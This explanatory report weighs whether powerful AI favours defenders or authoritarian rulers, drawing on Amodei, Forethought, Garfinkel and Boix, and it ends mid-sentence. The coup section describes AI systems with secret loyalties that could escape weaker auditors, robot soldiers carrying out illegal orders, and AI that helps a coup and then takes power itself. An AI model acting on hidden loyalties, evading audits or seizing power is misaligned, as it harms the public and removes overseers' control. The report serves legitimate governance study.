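# Does powerful AI favour defenders or authoritarian rulers in the long run?

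## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Researchers, AI developers and governments disagree about whether powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will, in the long run, be more helpful to people who protect themselves and others or to rulers who seek control over them. The question is part of AI governance, the study of how societies should steer the development and use of AI. Research on it also draws on older work about attack and defence in war, and about why dictatorships survive or fall.

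The question is difficult because the same AI capability can serve both defenders and authoritarian rulers. Suppose an AI system can read every message people in a country send, millions a day, and understand them about as well as an attentive human reader. A police force could use it to find people who seem to be planning a bombing, and a ruling party could use it on the same messages to find people who seem to dislike the party. The software would need almost no changes to switch between these uses.

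Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the ruling party's version in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that an AI looking across billions of conversations could find pockets of disloyalty as they form, and could list people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so. He grants that some of the tools he fears have legitimate defensive uses, but he worries that they tend to favour autocracies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI-driven progress would bring, covers both versions. Better surveillance could help authoritarian governments identify dissenters, and also help catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup, though whether stopping a coup is good depends on the government it targets.

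AI mostly changes how much human labour surveillance takes. A state could always open letters or record conversations in the street, but it needed people to read or listen, and the shortage of such people protected citizens where the law did not. Amodei gives the example of the US government, which could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, but until now would have struggled to sort through the recordings. AI could transcribe them all and assemble a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

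### The terms

Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in most intellectual work and can run in very many copies. Amodei's definition is more specific. He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, with millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Many systems now in use fall short of this projected level. Amodei thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave no such date in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by more than 100 experts. They found it plausible that by 2030 progress could stall, slow, keep its pace or accelerate dramatically. The arguments about the long run are therefore conditional on powerful AI being built,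 and a reader who doubts that it is close can still judge whether the conclusions would follow.

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another in AI capability. Training and running need to be distinguished because, as Amodei points out, some countries have data centres large enough to run frontier models at scale but cannot build the next one. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take back parameters that people have already copied, whether the person running the model is a dissident or a terrorist.

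The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to how much the defender must spend to stop them. Suppose that breaking into a hospital's network costs an attacker £10,000, and that keeping the attacker out would cost the hospital £100,000. Defence then costs ten times as much as attack. If AI halves both costs, the balance stays the same. If AI cuts only the hospital's cost, to £20,000 say, the balance moves a long way towards defence, even though the attack still costs £10,000.

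The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of international relations. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, explain that scholars there care about it because easier attack makes states both more able to use force and more afraid of others using it, so arms races and wars become more likely. With AI, there are many such balances. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that one AI system can favour attack in one domain and defence in another. They also suspect that attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting a single weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. This is a general argument, and they did not measure the advantage.

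Corsi and colleagues define defensive applications as systems that protect against, detect and respond to threats, and add that these make societies safer. This shows how easily a technical question gets mixed with a moral one. A censor's software for spotting protest plans detects what the censor considers a threat, but it doesn't make most people living under the censor safer.

This report defines the actors separately from the tools. A defensive actor is a person or body that uses AI mainly to protect itself or others from attack or coercion. An authoritarian actor is a state, company or group that seeks or holds power over others without effective checks, whatever the official form of government. An actor is accountable when courts, elections, rivals or other checks can stop it or remove it from power. An actor can be both defensive and authoritarian, such as a one-party state's security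 service that uses AI mainly to keep foreign hackers out of the country's power stations.

### Two questions that come apart

Whether AI makes attack or defence easier is a separate question from whether it leaves power concentrated and unchecked. People often assume that an advantage for defence would be good for freedom. Some argue for the connection, including the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who thinks free societies have done better where defence was easy. But surveillance of dissidents defends a regime, and an uprising is an attack on one. If every kind of defence improved at once, dictators would also become harder to dislodge.

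Much of the literature already distinguishes using AI for destruction from using it to concentrate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats highly destructive technologies and power-concentrating mechanisms as separate challenges. Amodei also discusses misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power under different headings, and he is considerably more worried about the second.

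The table below crosses the two questions and puts four kinds of actor where each has its clearest case.

| | Power stays divided and accountable | Power becomes concentrated and unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence becomes easier** | Democratic governments: hospitals and power grids keep intruders out, and courts can still rule against the state | Autocratic states: surveillance protects the regime, and uprisings against it fail |
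| **Attack becomes easier** | Small groups: terrorists or rebels can do enormous damage, but none of them can govern afterwards | AI companies: insiders who control a frontier model use it to take over a state |

The bottom right cell describes an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes state power using AI in place of human supporters. The group could be company insiders, but generals or a sitting president could also attempt it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers both outsiders and people already in office.

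Any of the four actors can move to another cell. Democracies normally have safeguards that keep the army and the intelligence services from turning on the population. Amodei worries that because very few people are needed to operate AI tools, a government could bypass safeguards that depend on many people's cooperation. It would then move from the left column to the right without any change in the offence-defence balance. AI companies can move as well. They control large data centres and frontier models, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. A company that sells security software under ordinary law belongs in the top left.

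Amodei ranks the actors he fears from most to least severe: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He acknowledges that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to write such a list, and readers may reasonably question why he puts AI companies last. He leaves out small groups because he covers them in his discussion of destruction.

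The two questions affect each other. If a handful of people could release an engineered disease, many citizens would probably accept far more surveillance than they do now, and the fear of attack would help concentrate power. Conversely, a population that can easily protect itself has less reason to put up with a strong protector.

### Why accountability is a better test than good intentions

Nobody can observe intentions, which makes it hard to answer the simpler question of whether AI gives more help to well-intentioned people than to ill-intentioned ones. A would-be dictator has good reason to claim to protect the public, and an honest leader may think differently after ten years in office. Even if intentions were known and fixed, a well-intentioned government that built a system for reading everyone's messages would one day hand it to a successor it did not choose.

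An outsider can check accountability by asking whether a court can order officials to switch the system off and whether officials have obeyed such orders before, whether voters or a board can remove the person in charge, and how many people would have to agree before the system acted against the public. Amodei raises the last question about autonomous weapons. His main fear is that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a handful operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants democracies to have powerful AI, but he compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body, and he asks for accountability from everyone, including those he wants to strengthen.

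The test also has gaps. Formal checks can fail in an emergency. A government accountable to its voters may not be accountable to anyone for what it does to foreigners. A court that takes a year to rule is a weak check on a system that acts in minutes. Accountability is therefore a matter of degree. An accountable body can still do harm, but people have a better chance of noticing and stopping it.

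### Four views

There are four main views on whom AI will favour. The authoritarian-rule view is that AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials whom dictators have always depended on and who could desert them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a ruler with loyal automated forces could suppress uprisings and cement his power. The democratic-lead view is that the only defence against an autocrat's powerful AI is AI of comparable strength, so a great deal depends on who is ahead when powerful AI arrives. Amodei holds this view, and he wants democracies to take the lead while accepting firm limits on how they use AI at home. The defensive-technology view is that the outcome depends on which tools people choose to build first. Buterin's programme, d/acc, would speed up defensive technologies that do not need a central authority, so that many people can protect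 themselves. The no-lasting-advantage view is that AI helps autocrats in some ways but leaves old weaknesses of autocratic rule in place. Its holders expect that rulers' early gains will tend to fade as opponents and other states adapt.

The views overlap. Amodei accepts much of what the authoritarian-rule view claims about dictators and their supporters, and that is a large part of why he wants democracies to be ahead in AI.

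### What could count as evidence

The long run means the period after both sides have had time to adopt the new tools and adjust to each other. That period may never come if one group first turns an early advantage into lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. Because the outcome lies in the future, evidence about it has to come from models, history and measurements of present systems.

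A model is a way to work out what follows from stated assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a distinction from the political scientist Samuel Huntington to explain when this is likely to help. A qualitative change introduces a new form of force, as the first dreadnought battleships did, while a quantitative change adds more of an existing one, as when Britain and Germany raced to build more dreadnoughts. The effects of a new form of force are hard to foresee because armies need new tactics, which they find partly by trial and error. Growth in numbers has more regular effects, so a model is more likely to help there. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that such growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later, and a model can show how a technology's early and lasting effects may favour opposite sides in this way. Whether AI will matter mainly by adding numbers has to be settled by other means,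 and Garfinkel and Dafoe allow that the greatest impact might come from a qualitative change nobody has foreseen.

History offers cases with known outcomes, but people often predicted those outcomes badly. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance far towards defence, although armies already had both. Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) recalls political forecasts that also went wrong. Some people expected liberal democracy to triumph for good, American policymakers believed trade would liberalise China, and many early hopes for the internet were that it would favour democracy. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will by its nature advance democracy and peace, as he expects it to advance health. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The past may also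 be a poor guide, since earlier weapons and surveillance tools needed large numbers of people to operate them and powerful AI might not.

Measurements of present systems are the most solid of the three, but they apply over the shortest period. Researchers can count the software flaws that an AI model finds, or compare unrest in places with and without AI surveillance. But Bengio and colleagues warn that scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, do not reliably predict even the tested model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Extending such a result over decades requires a further assumption about the direction of change, which a theoretical model can sometimes supply. For instance, if defenders should gain once they can find nearly every flaw in their own software, then the share of flaws they still miss is worth tracking from year to year.

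## The case that AI favours authoritarian rule

The authoritarian-rule view begins with how many people a ruler needs. No dictator personally guards the palace, collects the taxes and reads the mail. Other people do these things, and they can stop. The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers to stay in power.
2. These people can refuse orders, go on strike or change sides, and rulers hold back because of it.
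3. Powerful AI could do their jobs, and it would obey the ruler.
4. AI surveillance could stop opponents from organising.

If all four are true, AI weakens one of the main checks on rulers. That doesn't mean dictators will win, because a ruler who no longer fears his own army could still lose a war, or an election that he can't rig. The argument can also hold in part if one premise is false. For example, surveillance would still help a ruler without robot soldiers, and robot soldiers would still help a ruler whose opponents can organise freely.

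### Why rulers have needed other people

Selectorate theory, from political science, describes a leader's dependence on supporters using two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *Liberalism Forever* how the size of the coalition affects what leaders spend money on. Suppose a leader has £1 billion to spend. Divided among 1,000 generals and officials, that is £1 million each, which buys a lot of loyalty. Among 10 million voters, it is only £100 each, so the leader does better by building roads and schools that all of them can use. The theory implies that if AI does what a ruler used to need generals for, the winning coalition can shrink further, leaving the ruler with even fewer people to please.

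The threat of revolt may also explain why rulers gave people the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this as a game between the rich and the poor. When a revolt looks likely, the rich would rather pay higher taxes than risk losing everything. But the poor have little reason to trust a promise of higher taxes, because the rich can reverse them once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is hard to take back. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, reportedly said that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

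In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on why democracy spread and finds that rulers also needed the public to supply men for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and later educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. He is less convinced that rulers feared armed revolt, because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. That counts against rifles as a check on rulers, but it shows little about desertion or strikes, which the argument relies on.

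Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so even attempted coups are rare. But the check is only partial. The report notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from stepping in, and human soldiers and officials have carried out many massacres on their rulers' orders. Even without AI, then, a ruler would not have to replace everyone to escape the check.

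### Garfinkel on the vote and the value of labour

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies similar reasoning to the next thousand years. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until about two hundred years ago. Other trends have faded after about two centuries. Some small Greek states came close to full democracy for about that long before it died out, and witch-hunting in Europe took off in the early sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. Some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer. He thinks someone who knew only how long democracy had been spreading would have no good reason to be very optimistic about its future.

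He then draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. Before industrialisation the rich mostly owned land, which a government can easily split up and hand out, so they had a lot to lose from giving poor people the vote. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from state schools, because they needed educated workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, since crowds formed more easily in cities and states relied on mass armies.

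Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force if machines did all the work, and automated police could put down protests. The rich would no longer gain anything from paying for other people's schooling. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on their investments, so voters might demand far more redistribution. Garfinkel compares the present to a valley between industrialisation and automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy. He also argues that automation could help democracy in some ways. The rich may mind sharing less when there is far more to share, and automated vote counting and law enforcement could make democratic institutions harder to tamper with, though the same tools could protect a dictatorship.

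Garfinkel first gave an 80% chance that the share of people living under democracy will be substantially lower in a thousand years than today, assuming at least a million people exist then and humans still largely govern themselves. He later cut this to 65% and called the number mostly made up. He based the estimate mostly on how rare democracy has been in history and found the economic theories murkier, so the number is not the probability that AI ends democracy. In a reply to a commenter, he said with about 70% confidence that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than when he wrote. He also saw no sign that automation was yet playing a major part in democratic decline.

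Other commenters questioned the historical argument. One objected that Garfinkel had not shown how often centuries-long trends later reverse, and suggested staying closer to even odds until somebody had looked into it. Another asked why the record should start with the first states. If earlier bands of hunter-gatherers made decisions together, as the anthropologist Christopher Boehm believes, then dictatorship is the recent exception, though a further reply cited research suggesting that many of these societies were less equal than that. Democracy also looks fairly normal if one counts only industrialised states. Whether democracy looks unusual depends on the starting point, so the argument has to rely mainly on its explanation of why democracy spread.

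A commenter familiar with research on how democracies break down was more optimistic, because established democracies tend to be resilient. Garfinkel doubted that this resilience would preserve democracy for centuries if the conditions that produced it disappeared. Another commenter asked why automation would lead to a dictator rather than to rule by a fairly large class of owners. The difference matters for accountability, because a few thousand owners who can remove a leader are still a check on him, although they may do nothing for everyone else.

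### Whether people would lose their leverage

Garfinkel's argument depends on human labour losing most of its value, and some people who expect very capable AI deny that it will. The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people could specialise and trade with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do nearly everything people can) because they are far from perfect substitutes for it. Even if an AI system were better than any person at both designing medicines and planning weddings, it would make sense to leave the weddings to people if compute were scarce and medicines were worth far more. Goldstein and Salib think such trade could create many well-paid jobs, but that wages would fall if the most valuable work ran out or if AI competed with people for scarce necessities such as energy.

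Garfinkel answered a related objection with an imaginary economy that makes only cheese sandwiches. Automating the cheese factories raises demand for workers in the bread factories, much as past automation raised wages elsewhere. Once machines also make the bread, workers have no other jobs to move to. He said he was unsure how gains from specialisation affect this argument.

Even if wages stay high, people could lose their political leverage. A strike works when the employer can't easily replace the strikers. A singer might earn a fortune in an automated economy because audiences prefer human singers, but a singers' strike would not stop the police from working. The argument that AI favours authoritarian rule depends on the army, the police and the tax office being able to run without most of their staff, not on labour becoming worthless.

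Taxes also give citizens leverage over the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who argue that AI could gradually push people out of power, worry that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. They compare it to oil states, which can ignore their people because the money comes from elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib think the comparison fails. A Gulf state owns its oil and needs only a few citizens to extract and sell it. If private citizens own the AI, the state depends on them to pay their taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could still elect a government that took the profits and shared them out.

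This reply works best in a country that is already democratic. Voters can take a company's profits only if elections still decide who governs, and the authoritarian-rule view gives reasons to doubt that elections would. The owners' threat to stop production is also weaker against a government with automated forces that could seize the data centres.

### What keeps a democracy stable

The political scientist Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that the losers of an election accept the result when they expect to gain more from democracy than from backing a dictatorship. This is more likely when incomes are fairly equal, because the rich then don't expect voters to take much from them, and when the country is rich enough that higher taxes hurt less. It is also more likely when the wealthy can move their assets abroad, which limits how heavily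 any government can tax them. Their choice also depends on how hard it is to keep the opposition out of power by force or fraud.

AI would probably push these conditions in different directions. Boix expects it to make rich countries richer, which favours democracy, and to widen the gap between the owners of capital and most workers, which doesn't. He also thinks digital know-how is easy to move across borders. Von Knebel is less hopeful because, if compute resembles oil, an AI economy's wealth will sit in one place where a government can capture it. Both could be right about different assets, since a company can copy a model's parameters to another country but not a data centre.

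Boix's best evidence for optimism is that none of the 69 democratic breakdowns counted between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income per head above $10,000 (in constant dollars). He also expects elections to correct some of the damage from automation, because politicians who fear losing office should help the voters it has hurt, for instance by paying for retraining. But every rich democracy during that period still needed workers and soldiers. If wealth protected democracy partly because rich economies ran on educated labour, that protection could fade even while countries stayed rich. Von Knebel cites research finding that development makes a slide towards autocracy less likely to start but does little to stop one that has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that start to slide avoid breaking down.

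Elections are also a weaker check on those in power if politicians answer mainly to donors. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. The owners of AI could add to this concentration of donations.

He is more pessimistic about poorer countries. Many have grown by using cheap labour to make goods for richer ones, but companies with fully robotic factories could move production close to their customers. Poorer democracies might then lose the growth that supports them, and dictatorships might become less likely to democratise.

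Von Knebel thinks AI could also remove some of autocracy's old disadvantages. Democracies have tended to win wars partly because they had motivated soldiers and better technology, but automated weapons could make soldiers' motivation irrelevant. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might let a central authority process far more. He warns, however, that modern democracy is so young that there is little data on why it succeeded.

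### How AI could enable a coup

Economic changes like these would probably take years, but a coup can be over in a day. Forethought identifies three risk factors that could let a very small group carry one out.

The first is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, who would not have to keep earning its obedience as he does with human soldiers. Forethought doesn't expect armies to routinely deploy machines that obey one man in everything, because many people would object. It worries more about ambiguity and haste. In one of its scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a tense standoff with a rival. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders. Officers may also dislike the obvious remedy, letting the machines judge for themselves whether an order is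 lawful.

Another risk is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army while really serving someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI developer, who would not need to hold public office. In 2025, deception by AI systems was still basic and easy to detect, and it would have been very difficult to build such a loyalty into a major system without colleagues noticing. That could change if AI takes over most AI research, because fewer people would be involved. Detection methods will improve too, but nobody knows whether they will improve faster than ways of hiding loyalties.

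The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's. A group with such access could use it to design weapons or plan an ordinary political takeover, even if the army had not adopted AI at all. If everyone had equally good AI, different groups could keep each other in check. But rising costs could leave only a few developers at the frontier, or a government could merge them into one project. Within a developer, senior executives could demand access that they deny to their staff. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to catch, because auditors would have weaker AI than the people they audit.

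All three depend on AI much more capable than anything that existed in 2025. Physical work is a particular obstacle. Forethought accepts that robots need significant progress before they can match people at every task, though it cites an estimate that mass production could cut the cost of running a humanoid robot from about $18 an hour to below $1. A plotter might not have to wait for a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

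A more serious objection is that AI systems might not obey the ruler. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with leaders just as people's goals do. Disobedience would be bad for the ruler but might not be good for anyone else. Forethought considers the possibility that AI systems help with a coup and later take power themselves. The public would gain more from AI that reliably refuses illegal orders. A robot army that did this could be harder to misuse than a human one, if developers and governments chose to build it.

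### What each extra person adds

Simple arithmetic supports Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button". Suppose that an order needs 100 people, that each has a 2% chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that everyone complies is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before. The five would protect the public as well as the 100 did only if each had about a one-in-three chance of refusing. A ruler would probably pick the five for their loyalty, which makes such a high refusal rate even less likely.

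The calculation assumes that every person is essential, which is often false. If the order can go ahead with up to five of the 100 missing, it succeeds about 98% of the time, because on average only two people refuse. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. Boix explains that people join protests when they expect enough others to join, and soldiers may well behave the same way. Suppose the whole unit refuses as soon as one member does. The chance that nobody refuses is still 13%, but in the other 87% of cases the ruler loses all 100 people instead of two or three, and he can't easily carry out the order without them.

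Obedience can spread too. A soldier who has watched 50 others comply may lose the nerve to refuse, which raises the chance that all 100 comply above 13%. In the extreme case, all 100 always make the same choice and comply 98% of the time, as one person would.

That extreme case may describe AI soldiers well. Ten thousand drones running the same model would probably respond to the same order in much the same way, so they add many weapons but only about one independent decision. If the model refuses illegal orders, all the drones refuse, but a flaw that makes it comply would make them all comply. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, which would restore some of the independence that large numbers of people used to provide.

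### Keeping opponents apart

Surveillance makes it harder for protest to spread. Imagine 100 people who dislike their government. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on up to someone who joins only when the other 99 have. A single protester then brings out the whole group. But if the police find and detain the person who would have joined second, the protest stops at one, even though the remaining 98 are as unhappy as before.

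Dictators have had difficulty identifying their opponents because people hide their opinions from a government they fear. Boix argues that better information would let governments act before a revolt starts and punish fewer people, which would take fewer resources than indiscriminate repression and provoke less of a backlash. By 2017, China had 176 million surveillance cameras, many of which could turn the features of passers-by into data. Digital technology also helps protesters find each other, but Boix reports little evidence that it has helped opposition movements turn dictatorships into democracies. He expects AI mostly to favour whoever is already in power, though he thinks laws and civil society could prevent much of the abuse in strong democracies.

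Besides surveillance, Amodei fears that autocrats will use fully autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic advice. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Propaganda could come from a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes their opinions. Strategic advice could come from a "virtual Bismarck", named after the Prussian statesman, that would work out how best to use the other tools. Together the four tools account for most of the argument from human cooperation, because drones would replace soldiers who might refuse orders and propaganda would leave fewer people who wanted to resist.

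The claim about propaganda is the most speculative. Amodei thinks much more powerful models could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most, and he points to current users who have formed romantic attachments to chatbots or developed delusions while using them. These cases show that AI can strongly affect some people, but they are weak evidence that it could make a whole population accept a government they would otherwise rebel against.

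Opponents of a regime may also get new tools. Goldstein and Salib find it hard to say whether revolution will become less likely. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, on which new technology may make very powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to obtain. Rulers would then have more to fear from the public and more reason to make concessions. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. But he adds that weapons that spread far enough to deter a dictator would also reach people who want to use them against everyone else.

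Amodei doubts that opponents could keep up, because he thinks only AI of comparable power can counter these tools. People living under an autocrat would not have it. Even if several great powers had equally good AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, as the three superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On this view, those people could not free themselves without help from another country that had powerful AI.

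## The case that a democratic lead in AI decides the outcome

That help could come only from a country whose AI was able to get past the autocrat's defences. The democratic-lead view starts from this point. Its supporters think AI does not inherently favour any political system, so they expect the long-run outcome to depend on which governments lead and what they do with their lead.

Amodei has set out a detailed version of this case in three essays, from October 2024, January 2026 and June 2026. He has a stake in the question, because the chip controls he recommends would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

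### From no natural advantage to the need for a lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei was less hopeful about AI's effect on democracy than on health, because political conflict has two sides and both can use AI. Secret police may use the same models as the dissidents they pursue, whereas a malaria vaccine has no such opponent. If anything, he thought AI would favour autocrats by default, since it would probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

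Amodei suggested that if democracies controlled the most powerful AI, it might favour democracy everywhere, even inside autocracies. Democracies could offer people information and AI services that an autocratic government lacked the skill to block or monitor. Dictators survive partly because people who dislike the government don't know how many others do too. Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. He also hoped that better mental health and education would gradually weaken support for authoritarian leaders.

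This hope is hard to reconcile with the fears in his later work. Learning that millions of people share your opinion is useful if they can still act on it. If automated police can follow every protester, people may learn this too late. Democracies would therefore have to use their lead before autocrats had automated most of their forces, or do much more than inform people.

### Why defences would need comparable AI

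In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that both countries and a regime's opponents would be like mice in a war with humans if they lacked AI of comparable power. Whether countermeasures can make an autocrat's tools less effective, as some people hope, therefore depends on the balance of power in AI. For example, drones could shoot down drones, better security could keep hackers out, and people might learn to resist propaganda.

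He applies this reasoning even where the technology favours neither side. He thinks cyberattack and cyberdefence may be fairly evenly matched, but he still fears that the country with the best AI could break into any computer in the world. A large lead in AI could matter more than whether attack or defence has the advantage, just as a grandmaster can beat a beginner without the advantage of playing White.

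Because each generation of AI can help design and train the next, the leading country's advantage could also grow until no other country could catch up. Amodei concludes that an authoritarian country must not be the first to reach this point.

Nuclear weapons are another source of hope, because a country facing conquest by drones could threaten to use them. Amodei isn't confident that the threat would work. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker who relied on surveillance and propaganda might never give the country a clear moment to respond with nuclear weapons. Amodei says all of this may prove infeasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it will.

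According to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a lead in AI would not have to be large to decide the outcome. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison is an illustration, not an estimate, but much of the argument depends on whether it is roughly right.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a democratic lead in AI would decide the outcome. Suppose AI passes through 30 levels of capability. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could defeat one at level 29. If defenders can get by with slightly worse AI, the leader needs a very large lead to dominate them. Rivals can also shrink a lead by stealing the leader's models or training their own on those models' outputs. Military strength may also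 depend on how many drones and other weapons a country can manufacture, which better software can't increase quickly.

These points weaken the claim that whoever gets to powerful AI first will control everyone else. But they don't apply to a country with no advanced AI, or to citizens whose own government is the attacker.

### Whom Amodei fears most, and why

Amodei ranks dangerous actors by their access to AI, the political power they already have and any history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it has all three. China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. The party already runs a high-tech surveillance state, has used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, and exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims and have no say in what their government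 does.

He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, because they have the capability and some of the safeguards against misusing it are already eroding. Non-democratic countries with large data centres come next, because their governments could seize centres that foreign companies had built. He puts AI companies last because most of what a company would need to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

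The order is open to dispute. Companies would come first on access to AI alone, since they train the models. Legal barriers also protect poorly against a plot that nobody notices, such as Forethought's example of an executive who gives a military AI system a secret loyalty. In June 2026 Amodei himself wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. The ranking describes governments as they are now, but an election could give a less law-abiding leader control of the best AI.

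### The coalition

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, expand quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI if they supported its efforts to promote democracy, and it would have the military strength to resist those that refused. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer and giving up competing. He called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

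The June 2026 essay sets out more detailed terms. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another, including by sharing intelligence and making enough drones and cyberdefences for all members. They would also coordinate their safety rules and help each other if AI caused mass unemployment. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, such as oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures.

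The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Membership would then depend more on a government's conduct than on its official form, which is sensible if the aim is to prevent repression. But Amodei does not say who would inspect the members or who could expel one that broke the rules.

Denying chips to autocracies is also meant to make AI development safer. If democracies were three years ahead, they could spend an extra year testing a dangerous model and still be two years ahead. If their lead were only six months, the same year of testing would put them six months behind. Amodei calls the lead a buffer that democracies can "spend" on care. He thinks denial could provide a buffer of a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

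In January 2026 Amodei saw no comparable way to buy time by agreement. If every company in the democratic world stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. A reader commenting on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay, asked what evidence would cause China to stop. Amodei thinks biological weapons might be an exception, and that countries might agree on restraint there because even dictatorships don't want terrorists to have them.

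China's government rejects the principle behind the coalition. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. China has an obvious interest in getting the chips, just as American companies have one in staying ahead. Still, given this statement, Beijing is unlikely to see such a coalition as purely defensive.

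### Deterrence instead of predominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, agree that a state with far superior AI could gain complete control over its rivals. Unlike Amodei, they expect fear of sabotage to stop any country from getting that far ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that other states would feel threatened by a rival's AI project whether it succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the rival could dominate them, and if its developers lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it was finished. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because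 any attack would bring devastating retaliation.

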